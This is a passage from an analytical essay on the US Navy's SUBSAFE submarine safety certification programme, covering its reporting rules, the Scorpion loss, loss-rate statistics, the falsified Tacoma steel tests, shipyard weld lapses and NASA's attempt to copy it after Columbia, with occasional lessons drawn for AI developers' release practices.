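A yard must send headquarters an initial report within 24 hours of any significant problem with SUBSAFE compliance. Leveson's examples include defective material, malfunctioning systems, faulty processes and damaged equipment. The report must describe what happened, the apparent cause and what the yard has done so far. The cause can be preliminary, so the yard has no reason to wait until it fully understands the problem.

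NASA's team found a similar deadline at Portsmouth, where a final report on any problem that might affect another shipyard was due within ten days. The report had to give the underlying cause, the extent of the problem and the steps to prevent a repeat. The Navy circulates these reports because a bad batch of valves or a confusing procedure at one yard may already be causing trouble at another.

Thresher sank 132 days after quality staff at Portsmouth reported its faulty pipe joints, and the Bureau of Ships had still not heard about them. Under the current rule, the Bureau's successor should hear about such a finding the next day.

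Somebody at the yard still has to decide whether a problem is significant. The definition Leveson gives covers anything that affects the ship's safety, causes serious damage or injury, delays deployment or adds large costs. An officer who trusted the joints as Portsmouth's commander did might decide today that there was nothing to report. The definition makes that decision harder to defend, and an auditor who later found the test results could ask why headquarters had not received them.

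### Accountability without blame

Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE's audits "hold personnel at all levels accountable for safety". Leveson describes the same audits as a way to learn, meant to make submarines safer, not to judge individuals or assign blame. These aims are hard to combine. Workers who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes, and the Navy cannot fix a fault it does not know about. But if nobody has to answer for a careless signature, people may sign without checking the work.

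The programme's main answer is to treat a mistake differently from a failure to report one. NASA's team saw that the Portsmouth yard did not punish honest mistakes but could discipline a worker for keeping quiet about them. Suppose a welder realises that he used the wrong filler metal the day before. If he reports it, the yard can cut out the joint and find out how he got the wrong metal. If he says nothing and an auditor finds the error, the yard can trace the weld to him through its records and may discipline him for his silence.

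Portsmouth investigated such problems in meetings called critiques and held about 140 a year on non-nuclear work. Each took place within a day or two of the event and opened with statements from the people involved. The group then kept asking why the problem had happened until it reached a cause the yard could correct. Under the local union agreement, workers had to take part, but managers could not use the results to discipline them. For the most severe problems, all the senior managers joined the panel, and every level of management had to sign the report before it went to other yards.

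This seems a sensible compromise, though the evidence for it is thin. The evidence comes from one government yard in 2002, as described by visitors the Navy was hosting, and the protection depended on a local agreement that workers elsewhere may not have had. The yard's staff also said that the hardest part was finding out why a mistake had happened. They had tried several formal methods and found none clearly better than the others.

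Scoring can also discourage honest reporting. The Navy's shipyards recorded their deficiencies, both minor and serious, in a shared database, which produced an index comparing each yard's quality with an expected level. Managers could use the index to spot trends early. But a yard that recorded every fault could look worse than one that recorded only the faults it could not hide, so it is safer to use the index to decide what to ask than to judge which yards are doing well.

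### Backing, skills and a single customer

None of the three parties could hold up a submarine for long without support from above. Leveson writes that the structure "only works because of support from top management", and that when programme managers complain that the requirements will keep them from delivering, the requirements stand. That support failed in 1967, when the Chief of Naval Operations allowed USS Scorpion a shortened overhaul and deferred its SUBSAFE inspections. The three-party division gives little protection against an order from someone who outranks everyone at the meeting.

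The system also needs people who know enough to object, because a warrant is of little use if its holder does not understand the subject well enough to challenge a contractor. By 1998, NAVSEA was losing about 750 engineers a year to retirement and resignation. It then hired more than 1,000, for a net gain of only 300, and had the older engineers train the new ones. Even so, Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he was concerned about the Navy's ability to provide adequate technical support and oversight for its submarine programmes.

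Every year the programme's staff watch a film about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it happened. Leveson reports one test of how far this training reaches, in which sceptical visitors from NASA picked a sailor at random, asked him about SUBSAFE and got a full and correct account. The story is weak evidence about the average sailor, because it comes from Admiral Walt Cantrell, who was escorting the visitors and had an interest in impressing them. In NAVSEA's *Thresher 59th Remembrance, SUBSAFE Program* (2022), Rear Admiral Edward Anderson credited the programme's survival to the people who carry it out every day.

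Finally, the builder has only one customer, so it cannot sell the boat to a less demanding navy if it objects to a requirement. NASA's team summed up the Navy's position as "no certification, no submarine" and thought this made SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure. AI developers sell to many customers, none of whom can stop a release to the others.

Only two American companies build the Navy's submarines, so if the Navy refuses one, it cannot easily buy another elsewhere and has to be willing to wait for a boat it needs. When orders fell from five a year to one every two years in the early 1990s, Electric Boat, one of the two, had no other line of business, and the Navy worked closely with it to keep the essential skills.

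## The safety record since 1963

The Navy's best-known argument for SUBSAFE is a count of lost submarines. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified one. The only submarine it had lost after 1963 was the uncertified USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard.

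Leveson counts 15 earlier losses, while *SUBSAFE* (Lloyd, 2006), a NASA safety presentation, lists 16. The extra boat is R-19. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018), a list by the director of the Navy's history office, reports that the United States had transferred R-19 to the Royal Navy before a Canadian warship mistook it for a German submarine and rammed it. Fifteen is therefore the better count of American losses, though the difference hardly affects the comparison.

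The record appears to have held through early December 2026, despite some recent accidents. In October, the Navy removed the three senior leaders of USS South Dakota after what two members of Congress called a grounding (Slayton, 2026, *Entire command team of USS South Dakota relieved following grounding incident*). USS Connecticut hit an undersea mountain in 2021 and made it home, but it is still under repair. The Navy now expects it back in service in 2027 (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Heavily Damaged Submarine USS Connecticut Now Won't Return To Service Until 2027*).

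### USS Scorpion, 1968

After Thresher, the Navy planned to bring its existing submarines up to the SUBSAFE standard during their regular overhauls. The work took a long time, and commanders wanted the boats at sea. In July 1966 the Chief of Naval Operations approved Scorpion for a trial of shorter, cheaper and more frequent overhauls, according to *Submiss* (Bradley, 1999), an article a Senate aide wrote from declassified Navy records.

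The yard spent $3.2 million on Scorpion over eight months in 1967, $2.3 million of it on the reactor. A standard overhaul at the time took almost two years and cost over $20 million. Scorpion left the yard without a working emergency blow system or the new emergency shut-off valves for sea water. To compensate, the Navy limited the boat to 500 feet instead of its original 700, and later lowered the limit to 300 because of leaking valves. In April 1968, the month before Scorpion sank, a Navy memorandum gave 1974 as the expected date of full certification.

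SUBSAFE itself had added to the pressure on the yards. Leveson notes that its quality requirements and extra inspections had made critical parts such as seawater piping scarce.

Nobody has established why Scorpion sank, so it is unclear whether certification would have saved it. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have mitigated. The court of inquiry had likewise concluded that the missing SUBSAFE work had nothing to do with the loss. Leveson stresses the deferred inspections and missing equipment, but thinks the most likely cause was one of the boat's own torpedoes exploding on board, and torpedoes are outside SUBSAFE's scope.

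Bradley disagrees about the torpedo. He points out that photographs of the wreck show no torpedo damage and that the debris came from the area above the battery. He suspects that water entered through the trash disposal unit, which needed a new latch, one of 109 outstanding repairs. SUBSAFE covers that unit, so if he is right, certification might well have prevented the loss. But he has no direct evidence of a leak there.

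A third explanation falls between these two. According to the acoustic analysis in *Another Theory On The Loss Of USS Scorpion* (2010), hydrogen from the battery exploded twice within half a second. The explosions did not breach the pressure hull, but the crew could no longer control the boat's depth, and the hull collapsed about 22 minutes later. Bruce Rule, who also disputes the Navy's account of Thresher, defended the explosion theory again in IUSSCAA's *Why the Scorpion Was Lost* (2018). If the theory is right, SUBSAFE could not have prevented the explosions, but a working emergency blow might still have brought the boat up in those 22 minutes if someone could operate it.

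Sullivan's statement was therefore too confident. NAVSEA has since described Scorpion as sinking "for unknown reasons", and if that is right, the Navy cannot rule out that certification would have helped. The evidence against the popular theory of a Soviet attack is much firmer. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the court heard 76 witnesses and discarded that theory, and Cox puts its likelihood at about zero.

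The Navy quietly dropped the shortened overhauls after the loss, but it is still short of submarines. Government auditors found that it lost about 15,000 operational days to maintenance delays over ten years (Peck, 2026, *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*). The Navy has also waived the post-shakedown period for a new attack submarine, when the yard fixes problems found in the first months at sea. The director of submarine programmes called this a "calculated risk" (Hill, 2026, *US Navy ditch SSN post-shakedown in ‘calculated risk’*). Skipping that period differs from deferring a SUBSAFE inspection, but both give up yard time for time at sea.

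### The reviews of 1984 to 1986

In 1984, 16 years after the Navy last lost a submarine, NAVSEA ordered an evaluation of the whole SUBSAFE programme to check that people were still applying it with discipline. Auditors found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and several SUBSAFE components failed in service. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior specialists to visit submarine facilities and examine the work. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency.

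The reviewers found what Sullivan called "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat standards as goals and were lax about some aspects of how submarines were configured. The court of inquiry had made the same complaint about Portsmouth in 1963, and the problem had returned within about twenty years.

The Navy responded mainly by changing who checked the work, through the independent safety office and the audits of whole organisations. Leveson adds that staff had assumed a second audit would find nothing once they had finished the first.

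These reviews found that discipline was slipping in years when the Navy lost no submarines, so the loss record alone would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, Lloyd describes the results of a 1969 inspection of USS Queenfish as "surprisingly poor" and says they showed that SUBSAFE's controls were not robust enough. In both cases, the Navy found the weakness by checking for it, without first losing a submarine.

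A long safe period can also make the problem worse. In a 2019 lecture reported by NAVSEA, Sullivan said that after a couple of generations of turnover, the people in charge have not lived through the disaster that produced the rules. In WHRO's *After its own submarine tragedy, the U.S. Navy adopted a safety program*, Leveson similarly asked how to convince people who have never had an accident that they could still have one.

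### USS San Francisco, 2005

On 8 January 2005, USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain south of Guam at high speed. The impact killed one man, injured 25 and wrecked the bow. But the pressure hull did not flood, the reactor kept running and the emergency blow system worked. The boat surfaced and returned to port under its own power. The Navy later repaired it with parts from a retired submarine.

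Leveson reports that people in SUBSAFE regard the accident as a success and credit their control of materials, work and records. *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022), a message to shipbuilding workers, similarly credits robust design and good workmanship for the survival of San Francisco, Connecticut and USS Hartford after serious collisions.

The San Francisco collision is better evidence for SUBSAFE than another year without an accident would be, because it tested the hull and the means of getting back to the surface. SUBSAFE certifies both, and both worked. On Thresher's sister boat Tinosa, by contrast, ice had blocked the air system.

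Still, nobody knows how an uncertified submarine of the same design would have fared. The Navy might have built the hull just as strong without SUBSAFE. The programme could not have kept the boat from hitting the mountain, because it does not cover navigation. It also does not cover what happens to other vessels. In 2001, USS Greeneville came up under a Japanese training ship while its crew was demonstrating an emergency blow off Oahu, killing nine people.

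### How many losses to expect

The usual way to test the record is to estimate how many submarines the Navy would have lost since 1963 if nothing had changed. The estimate varies a lot with the comparison period.

| Earlier losses used for comparison | Losses | Years | Expected in the next 63 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-combat losses, 1915–1963 | 16 | 48 | 21 |
| The same, without the wartime losses | 12 | 44 | 17 |
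| 1946–1963 only | 3 | 18 | 10 or 11 |
| 1946–1963, flooding only | 1 | 18 | 3 or 4 |

The first row is the least fair comparison, although it gives the most impressive contrast. Several of the early boats were primitive, and one sank after acid from its battery ate into the hull. The wartime figures are also unreliable. The list of 16 includes S-26, which an American patrol vessel rammed after mistaking it for a German boat, but leaves out four submarines that ran aground during the war. The true number of accidents may be higher still, because the official cause is unknown for 15 of the 52 submarines lost in the war, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Lost With All Hands*.

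The post-war years make a better comparison, and even there the fall in losses is large and unlikely to be luck. If the risk had stayed the same since 1946, the chance that at most one of the four losses in those 81 years would occur in the last 63 would be about 4 per cent.

A smaller fleet doesn't explain the fall either, because the Navy had an average of about 101 submarines both from 1946 to 1963 and from 1964 to 2026. The yearly totals in the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1917-* add up to about 1,820 submarine-years from 1946 to 1963 and 4,580 from 1964 to 2001. The estimate for 2002 to 2026, about 1,800 submarine-years, assumes a constant fleet of 72, the number in commission according to NAVSEA's *Fleet Size* (2015). The fleet was larger than average in the 1960s and 1980s and is smaller now.

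The share of that service performed by certified submarines is harder to estimate, because the Navy took years to certify its older boats. If we guess cautiously that certification covered the whole fleet only from 1975, the year after Scorpion was due for it, that leaves about 4,900 submarine-years without a loss. The true rate is then below one loss in about 1,630 submarine-years, with 95 per cent confidence. At that limit, a fleet of 72 could still lose a submarine about every 23 years.

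By the same arithmetic, an AI developer that had released 20 models without a catastrophe could rule out only a risk above about 14 per cent per release. Even that limit assumes each release carries the same risk, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

### What sank the submarines

SUBSAFE can take credit only for preventing the kinds of loss it covers. Few of the post-war losses clearly belong to that group.

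| Submarine | What happened | Within SUBSAFE's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Cochino, 1949 | Electrical fire, then battery explosions | No |
| Stickleback, 1958 | Lost power and came up in front of an American warship, which rammed it | Mostly not, though slow flooding then sank it |
| Thresher, 1963 | Probably flooded, and could not blow its tanks | Yes |
| Scorpion, 1968 | Unknown; several theories begin with an explosion | Disputed |

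Only Thresher was clearly lost to the kind of failure SUBSAFE exists to prevent. Even if Rule is right that it did not flood until its hull collapsed, its ballast system failed, and SUBSAFE is also meant to prevent such recovery problems. But one loss in 18 years is very little to estimate a rate from. If a single such loss were equally likely in any year from 1946 to 2026, there would be about a 22 per cent chance of it happening by the end of 1963. The post-war figures therefore cannot show that SUBSAFE reduced flooding losses.

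The longer list gives somewhat stronger support. About five of the 16 losses look like failures to keep water out or recover from flooding: F-4, S-5, Squalus, O-9 and Thresher. At that rate, the Navy would have lost six or seven more submarines to flooding since 1963. However, S-5 and Squalus flooded through the main air intake, which mattered far more on a diesel submarine than it does on a nuclear one.

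Submarine losses from causes that SUBSAFE does not address, such as fire and collision, have also fallen since 1963. The Navy lost two submarines to such causes between 1946 and 1963. At that rate it would have lost about seven more in the next 63 years, but it has lost at most one, Scorpion, if an explosion sank it. Something other than SUBSAFE must have made submarines safer, and it may have reduced flooding as well.

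The move to nuclear power is one likely reason the safety record improved after 1963. Cochino and Stickleback ran on diesel engines and batteries. A nuclear submarine depends much less on its battery and does not need to come up regularly to recharge it, so it is less exposed to battery explosions and to ships passing overhead. Naval Reactors, which was already strict before 1963, oversees the reactor under separate rules. Designs, sonar and crew training also improved over the same decades.

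The safety record also depends on what counts as a loss. A fire on USS Bonefish in 1988 killed three men and damaged the boat so badly that the Navy retired it. An arsonist set fire to USS Miami in a shipyard in 2012, and the Navy dropped its plans to repair the submarine when the estimated cost passed $700 million. Neither fire counts as a loss because neither submarine sank. USS Guitarro did sink at its pier in 1969, but it was still under construction, and the Navy later raised and finished it. Leaving Guitarro out is at least consistent, since the list of 16 also omits a boat that sank on a test dive before it was commissioned.

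### Other navies

Nuclear power and modern engineering did not give every navy a good record. Cox's list shows that the Soviet Union and Russia lost five nuclear submarines in service at sea between 1970 and 2000:

- K-8, after a fire in 1970
- K-429, on a test dive in 1983
- K-219, after an explosion in a missile tube in 1986
- K-278, after an electrical fire in 1989
- Kursk, after a torpedo exploded in 2000

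The Soviet comparison suggests that American practice made a difference, but it does not isolate the effect of SUBSAFE. Fires and explosions, which SUBSAFE does not cover, caused four of the five losses. The Soviet navy also differed from the American one in its reactors, shipyards and crew training.

Britain is a closer comparison. According to published naval histories, the last British submarine to sink at sea was HMS Affray in 1951, so Britain's good safety record began twelve years before SUBSAFE. *The Management of Safety of Warships* (Chalmers and Brown) describes the Ministry of Defence's own safety procedure, which applies to surface ships as well as submarines and includes fire resistance and structural strength. Britain would expect fewer losses anyway because its fleet is much smaller, but its record still suggests that a navy can have a good safety record with a broader and differently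 organised system.

### What certification can take credit for

SUBSAFE introduced new equipment as well as new paperwork, and the loss record can't be used to separate their effects. After Thresher, the Navy improved the emergency blow system and fitted controls that let the crew shut seawater valves from a central panel. These changes would have made submarines safer even if the Navy had kept poor records. Certification probably helped by ensuring that yards installed the equipment, tested it and kept it working. The reviews of the 1980s show that this discipline slips easily when nobody enforces it.

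The case for certification therefore rests more on what happened to particular boats than on the number of losses. A yard would now have to deal with joints like Thresher's before the boat sailed, and San Francisco's blow system worked when the crew needed it. It is reasonable to believe that certification has prevented at least one sinking since 1963, but nobody can say how many.

The loss of Scorpion complicates even that judgement. The Navy's claim that it has never lost a certified submarine excludes Scorpion, the one submarine it has lost since the program began. That is fair if the question is whether certification works when the Navy carries it out in full, because Scorpion never went through the process and so can't show that it failed.

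Excluding Scorpion is less fair when judging whether having SUBSAFE keeps submariners safe. Medical researchers usually count trial patients who stop taking a drug in the group assigned to it, because a treatment that people often skip does less good in practice. By the same rule, Scorpion belongs in SUBSAFE's record. The programme had existed for nearly five years when Scorpion was lost, and the Navy knew what work the boat needed and chose to postpone it.

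Even counting Scorpion, there has been one loss, compared with the ten or eleven expected at the post-war rate. But counting it changes what another organisation should copy. If an AI company exempted its most urgent model from an excellent release process, its record for fully reviewed releases would stay perfect whatever that model did. The Navy's most senior officer granted its exemption under pressure to get submarines back to sea.

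## The falsified steel tests, 1985 to 2017

Some submarines the Navy certified contain steel that failed its tests. From 1985 to 2017 Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, changed failing results to passing ones for castings, which are parts made by pouring molten steel into moulds. Shipbuilders used these castings in submarine hulls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she falsified results for more than 240 batches. These made up about half of the castings the foundry produced for the Navy and affected 30 submarines.

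The foundry had two owners before Bradken bought it in 2008. Bradken was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings, and its customers included both companies that build American submarines, Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding.

### The test at −100°F

Many of the false results came from toughness tests at −100°F (−73°C). In the usual version, the Charpy test, a technician cuts a small notched bar from the steel, cools it and breaks it with a swinging hammer. Tougher steel absorbs more energy before it breaks. The Navy wanted evidence that a hull would not crack in a collision or in battle.

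Thomas told investigators that she might have changed results because testing at −73°C was "a stupid requirement", according to The Columbian's *U.S.: Company provided subpar steel for Navy submarine hulls* (2020). Her objection has some basis, since sea water freezes at about −2°C and no submarine hull gets anywhere near as cold as the test. But steel also becomes more brittle under a sudden load, such as an explosion, and testing a small bar at a very low temperature is a cheap, rough way to check that the metal has a margin of toughness.

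If Thomas thought the requirement was wrong, she was well placed to argue against it. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy’s Leading Supplier of High-Strength Submarine Steel Provided Subpar Metal* (2020) reports that an industry society gave her an award in 2014 and called her a "world-class expert". The foundry could also have asked the Navy for permission to depart from the specification. Its engineers might well have refused, but they would have decided using the real figures. By changing the figures, Thomas made the decision herself, without the engineers knowing there was one to make.

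She made no money from it. Her lawyer blamed pressure at work, and the judge called it "a crime of pride and ego".

### How a false result passed every check

A falsified batch went through these steps on its way into a submarine:

1. A technician at the foundry broke the test pieces and wrote the results on a card. Nobody has accused the technicians of dishonesty.
2. Thomas altered the results and certified that the steel met the Navy's specification. She worked for the seller, which could deliver the casting as specified only if it passed.
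3. The shipbuilder received the casting with complete, signed paperwork. Even a full chemical analysis on arrival could have missed the problem, because steel with the right ingredients can still be brittle if the foundry gets the heat treatment wrong.
4. The shipbuilder used the casting and billed the Navy for a part that met the specification.
5. When the submarine came up for certification, the programme manager, the technical authority and the safety office all relied on the same false result.

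The division of powers at the certification meeting did not protect against the falsified tests, because none of the three reviewers had measured the steel. An auditor who traced a casting back to its toughness results would have found a certificate from a respected expert. The Navy also exempts suppliers of new material from its regular audits of organisations.

The Department of Energy's *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (2022), a warning to the department's nuclear sites, explains that routine inspections would probably not have identified the bad steel because some of the falsified tests were destructive. Checking a Charpy result requires breaking another piece of steel from the same batch.

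The length of the fraud suggests that the buyers seldom did so. Suppose they had sent metal from one randomly chosen batch to an outside laboratory about every three years, and the laboratory had caught false results only half the time. Since the results for half the batches were false, each retest would have had a one-in-four chance of exposing Thomas, and ten retests would have had about a 94 per cent chance of catching her at least once.

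Reading the technicians' cards would have taken even less effort. Investigators later found the 240 batches by comparing the company's internal records with the results Thomas had certified. An auditor who made the same comparison for three random batches would have had about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified result. The figure of 240 is a minimum, because this method would miss any result that Thomas changed without leaving a trace.

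The Navy had some warning that a steel supplier might cheat. In September 2010, a criminal complaint accused another company of fraud over steel parts for Virginia-class submarines, according to Jane's Defence Weekly's *Bristol Alloy accused of fraud over Virginia parts* (2010). Thomas continued falsifying test results for more than six years after the complaint.

### Existence, truth and relevance

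The reader of a signed test record still has to establish three separate things, each of which needs a different check.

| Property | How to check it | Tacoma steel |
|---|---|---|
| A record exists | Look for it in the file | Yes |
| The record is true | Compare it with the original data, or repeat the test | False for about half the batches |
| The test measures what matters | Compare test results with how the steel behaves in realistic trials or in service | Thomas doubted it, but the Navy required the test |

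Test results can be misleading even when a laboratory reports them honestly, as happened with the pressure tests on pipe joints in Thresher's era.

Objective quality evidence (OQE) only has to be verifiable. Thomas's results were verifiable, since anyone with the cards or some spare steel could have shown them to be false, but nobody did for 32 years. The same weakness arises wherever an organisation tests its own product and shows outsiders only the results, as AI developers often do.

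### A successor looks at the cards

Thomas planned to retire in 2017. That May, a metallurgist whom Bradken was training to replace her noticed suspicious results and told the company. This seems to have been the first handover of her job at Tacoma in 32 years. Banks often make employees in sensitive jobs take two weeks' leave a year so that a stand-in might notice anything they have been hiding.

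Bradken fired Thomas and told the Navy about the discrepancies. It then suggested that they were not fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). The company later admitted that its misleading statements had hindered the Navy's investigation and its efforts to deal with the risk. Bradken's parent company, Hitachi Construction Machinery, stressed in *Our sub-subsidiary has reached a global resolution* (2020) that Bradken had reported the problem immediately, but did not mention the misleading statements.

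Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's managers knew about the fraud before May 2017. Their conduct afterwards is in some ways more worrying than Thomas's, because by then several people had reason to suspect the truth. The Navy needed to know quickly which submarines were at risk, but Bradken had a financial interest in understating the problem.

### Prison, a settlement and more orders

Thomas pleaded guilty to major fraud against the United States in November 2021. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. KNKX's *Metallurgist from Auburn gets 2.5 years for faking tests* (2022) reports that prosecutors asked for nearly six years and her lawyer asked for probation. In February 2022 the judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine.

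Bradken paid $10,896,924 in a civil settlement, half of it as restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. The agreement covers only the years from 2009. The government also charged Bradken with major fraud, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company reformed. Bradken had to create jobs overseeing its laboratory, install a record system with controls against fraud, and publish an account of its mistakes in a trade magazine.

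The detailed records made a conviction possible. At Tacoma, prosecutors could compare the figures Thomas had certified with the original ones, and she acknowledged that the alterations were in her handwriting. After Thresher sank, by contrast, the court of inquiry declined to charge any individual with negligence.

Criminal liability did not deter Thomas. A long prison sentence does little to deter someone who does not expect to be caught, and every year without a check gave her more reason to feel safe. She was not after money, so a larger fine might not have stopped her either. The threat of prosecution probably works better when someone also compares a few records with the originals each year.

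The Navy also could not easily punish the company by taking its business elsewhere. Bradken was one of very few American foundries making such castings, and both shipbuilders were still using steel from Tacoma in 2021, according to The War Zone's *Metallurgist Admits To Falsifying Navy Submarine Steel Strength Test Results*.

### How much danger there was

Nobody has alleged that the steel caused any submarine's hull to fail. In 2020 James Geurts, then the Navy's head of acquisition, said the Navy believed it had "mitigated any potential risk" to submarines in service. It had also checked the material for new ones. Thomas's lawyer said the government's testing did not suggest that any submarine was structurally unsound, according to The Day's *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs*.

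The danger was probably limited. Steel that fails a toughness test at −73°C may still be tough enough at the temperature of the sea. Brittle steel also usually breaks from an existing crack or flaw, so regular inspections for cracks reduce the risk even though they cannot measure toughness. The Navy is now monitoring some of the substandard parts.

Design margins are a weaker defence in this case than they may seem. Some years earlier, the Navy investigated faulty pipe welds on Virginia-class submarines. Fein's *Navy Report* quotes its conclusion that a failed weld "would leak but not break", giving the crew time to act. But that kind of argument assumes tough metal, in which a crack grows slowly, and Thomas's false results concealed how tough the steel was.

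The absence of failures is also limited evidence, because the tests concerned collisions and attacks, which few submarines ever experience. USS San Francisco survived a collision in 2005, but the Navy had commissioned it in 1981, before the fraud began. USS Hartford and USS Connecticut, which also survived serious collisions, entered service in the 1990s. The government has not disclosed which submarines have the bad steel, so outsiders cannot tell whether either collision tested it. At sentencing, the judge said "we don't know the full ramifications of this fraud", even after an exhaustive Navy investigation, according to Naval Today's *Former metallurgist convicted of falsifying steel-test results for US Navy subs*.

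SUBSAFE's strongest defence is traceability. Because the Navy keeps records of which material goes where, it could link the bad batches to 30 submarines and assess them. By 2022 the work had cost nearly $14 million, more than Bradken's whole settlement, and had taken 50,000 hours of engineering, or about ten months of one engineer's time for each submarine.

The Department of Energy had a harder time tracing parts. It thought its nuclear sites very likely had some from the same foundry, but distributors had sold most of them, sometimes after holding them in stock for an unknown time. The parts could also carry any of three company names. In April 2022, almost five years after the discovery, the department was still asking its sites to find out whether they had bought any.

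Traceability would have been much less useful without the original test data. If Thomas had destroyed the technicians' records, the Navy would have known where the castings were but not which half were suspect. Investigators would face the same problem if a certification system kept only the final certificates.

### Later lapses at shipyards and suppliers

In 2019 a former welder at Huntington Ingalls, which owns Newport News Shipbuilding, pleaded guilty to falsifying submarine inspection records, an offence that carried up to five years in prison. The Day's *Whistleblower accuses Navy shipbuilders of ignoring nuclear sub testing procedures* reports that the company had fired him in 2016. The article also covers a separate lawsuit by Ari Lawrence, a former senior engineer in the company's submarine division. He accused the company of using unqualified people to install a sonar-absorbing hull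 coating and of falsifying records to hide their mistakes.

A larger problem came to light at Newport News in 2024, when the yard's president announced on 27 September that some welders had "knowingly violated weld procedures". According to Stars and Stripes (2024), other shipbuilders had found the faulty welds, and the company then reported them to the Navy and the Department of Justice. The Navy Secretary told Congress that 26 ships were affected, as *Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard* (2024) reports. Three were already in service, including the submarines USS Hyman G. Rickover and USS New Jersey. The Navy had commissioned New Jersey 13 days before the yard's announcement.

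The company said that fewer than two dozen welders were involved and that it had seen no sign of malicious intent. *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reports that the welds were not on parts that would affect the ships' safety or operation. Still, if these welders signed for their work, as SUBSAFE welders must, they created false records as well as bad welds. An inspector who sees only the finished joint may not be able to tell that the welder skipped a step, such as heating the steel first, but a colleague working nearby might.

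Two settlements from 2026 have less to do with submarine test records. In January a Teledyne subsidiary agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle claims that it had supplied military aircraft parts that did not meet specifications, according to the Department of Justice's *Teledyne Electronic Safety Products Agrees to Pay $1.5M*. In March W International, a submarine supplier, settled claims that it had overcharged for welding tables in a project partly funded through a Navy contract with Electric Boat.

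Insiders reported the problems in the Tacoma, coating, Newport News weld and W International cases. These cases may make formal inspections look less effective than they are, because faults that inspectors find and yards repair seldom make the news. But insiders can see things that never reach the certification file, and American law gives them a financial reason to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, a private citizen can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Department of Justice reported that the former employee who brought the W International case received $1,863,750.

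## NASA's attempt to borrow the Navy's method

Sean O'Keefe had been Secretary of the Navy before he took over NASA in December 2001, and he thought the space agency could learn from the submarine force. In August 2002 the two organisations began the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange to compare how they kept crews safe. NASA's experience after that is a good test of whether SUBSAFE works elsewhere, because NASA had skilled engineers and, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003, a very strong reason to change.

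### The exchange before Columbia

NASA's team published its interim findings on 20 December 2002. Some of its comparisons were blunt:

- Each NASA programme manager had full authority over technical requirements and could negotiate changes, which the Navy's programme managers could not.
- NASA's safety staff advised programmes, did technical work for them and checked their compliance, and these roles sometimes conflicted.
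- NASA did not routinely trace critical parts back through their records before a launch, as the Navy's auditors did before certification.

The team's suggestions were milder. It proposed that NASA consider a separately funded office to check compliance, but doubted that central technical authority would be practical at the agency. It also wrote that its suggestions did not mean NASA's safety processes were inadequate.

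The Navy's return visits had begun in November, when its team attended meetings of NASA's safety advisers in Houston. According to Sullivan, 40 people from NAVSEA then visited Kennedy Space Center in Florida from 13 to 17 January 2003 to learn how NASA prepared a shuttle for launch. Columbia lifted off from there during the visit, on 16 January.

### The loss of Columbia

About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, hot air entered the damaged wing and melted its structure. Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts. *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing, reproduces the investigators' account.

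The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures. The shuttle's specifications allowed no debris to hit the heat shield, but each safe return made the foam look more like a minor maintenance problem. Portsmouth's managers had reasoned similarly about pipe joints that had survived forty deep dives.

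NASA could keep flying despite such problems by formally waiving its technical specifications. The shuttle had more than 3,000 of these waivers, and more than a third had gone unreviewed for ten years, according to the House Committee on Science's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2003). The programme that created the waivers also had to meet the launch schedule.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without pictures, using a computer model meant for objects about 400 times smaller than the foam. The managers treated the missing evidence as a reason not to worry, whereas SUBSAFE would not certify a submarine with evidence missing.

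### What the Board saw in the Navy

The Board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that checks rockets for the Air Force. It thought the Navy's most important practice was to keep control of technical requirements and waivers away from managers responsible for cost and schedule. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety. Programmes also paid for their own safety support, so they sustained what the Board called "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them".

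The Board took lessons about dissent and institutional memory from Naval Reactors. Leaders there taught that if nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves. The director served at least eight years, and staff recorded the reason for every technical requirement. NASA's engineers, by contrast, often reported their findings in slides, which could leave out important qualifications.

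The Aerospace Corporation sent the Air Force a formal letter confirming that a rocket was ready to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches Aerospace had checked, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The checks may explain only part of the gap, because the rockets and customers also differed.

The Board's picture of SUBSAFE was probably somewhat flattering. The Board relied on the Exchange's interim report, which the Navy had reviewed and helped word, and on a presentation by Admiral Cantrell, who also supplied the story of the well-informed sailor.

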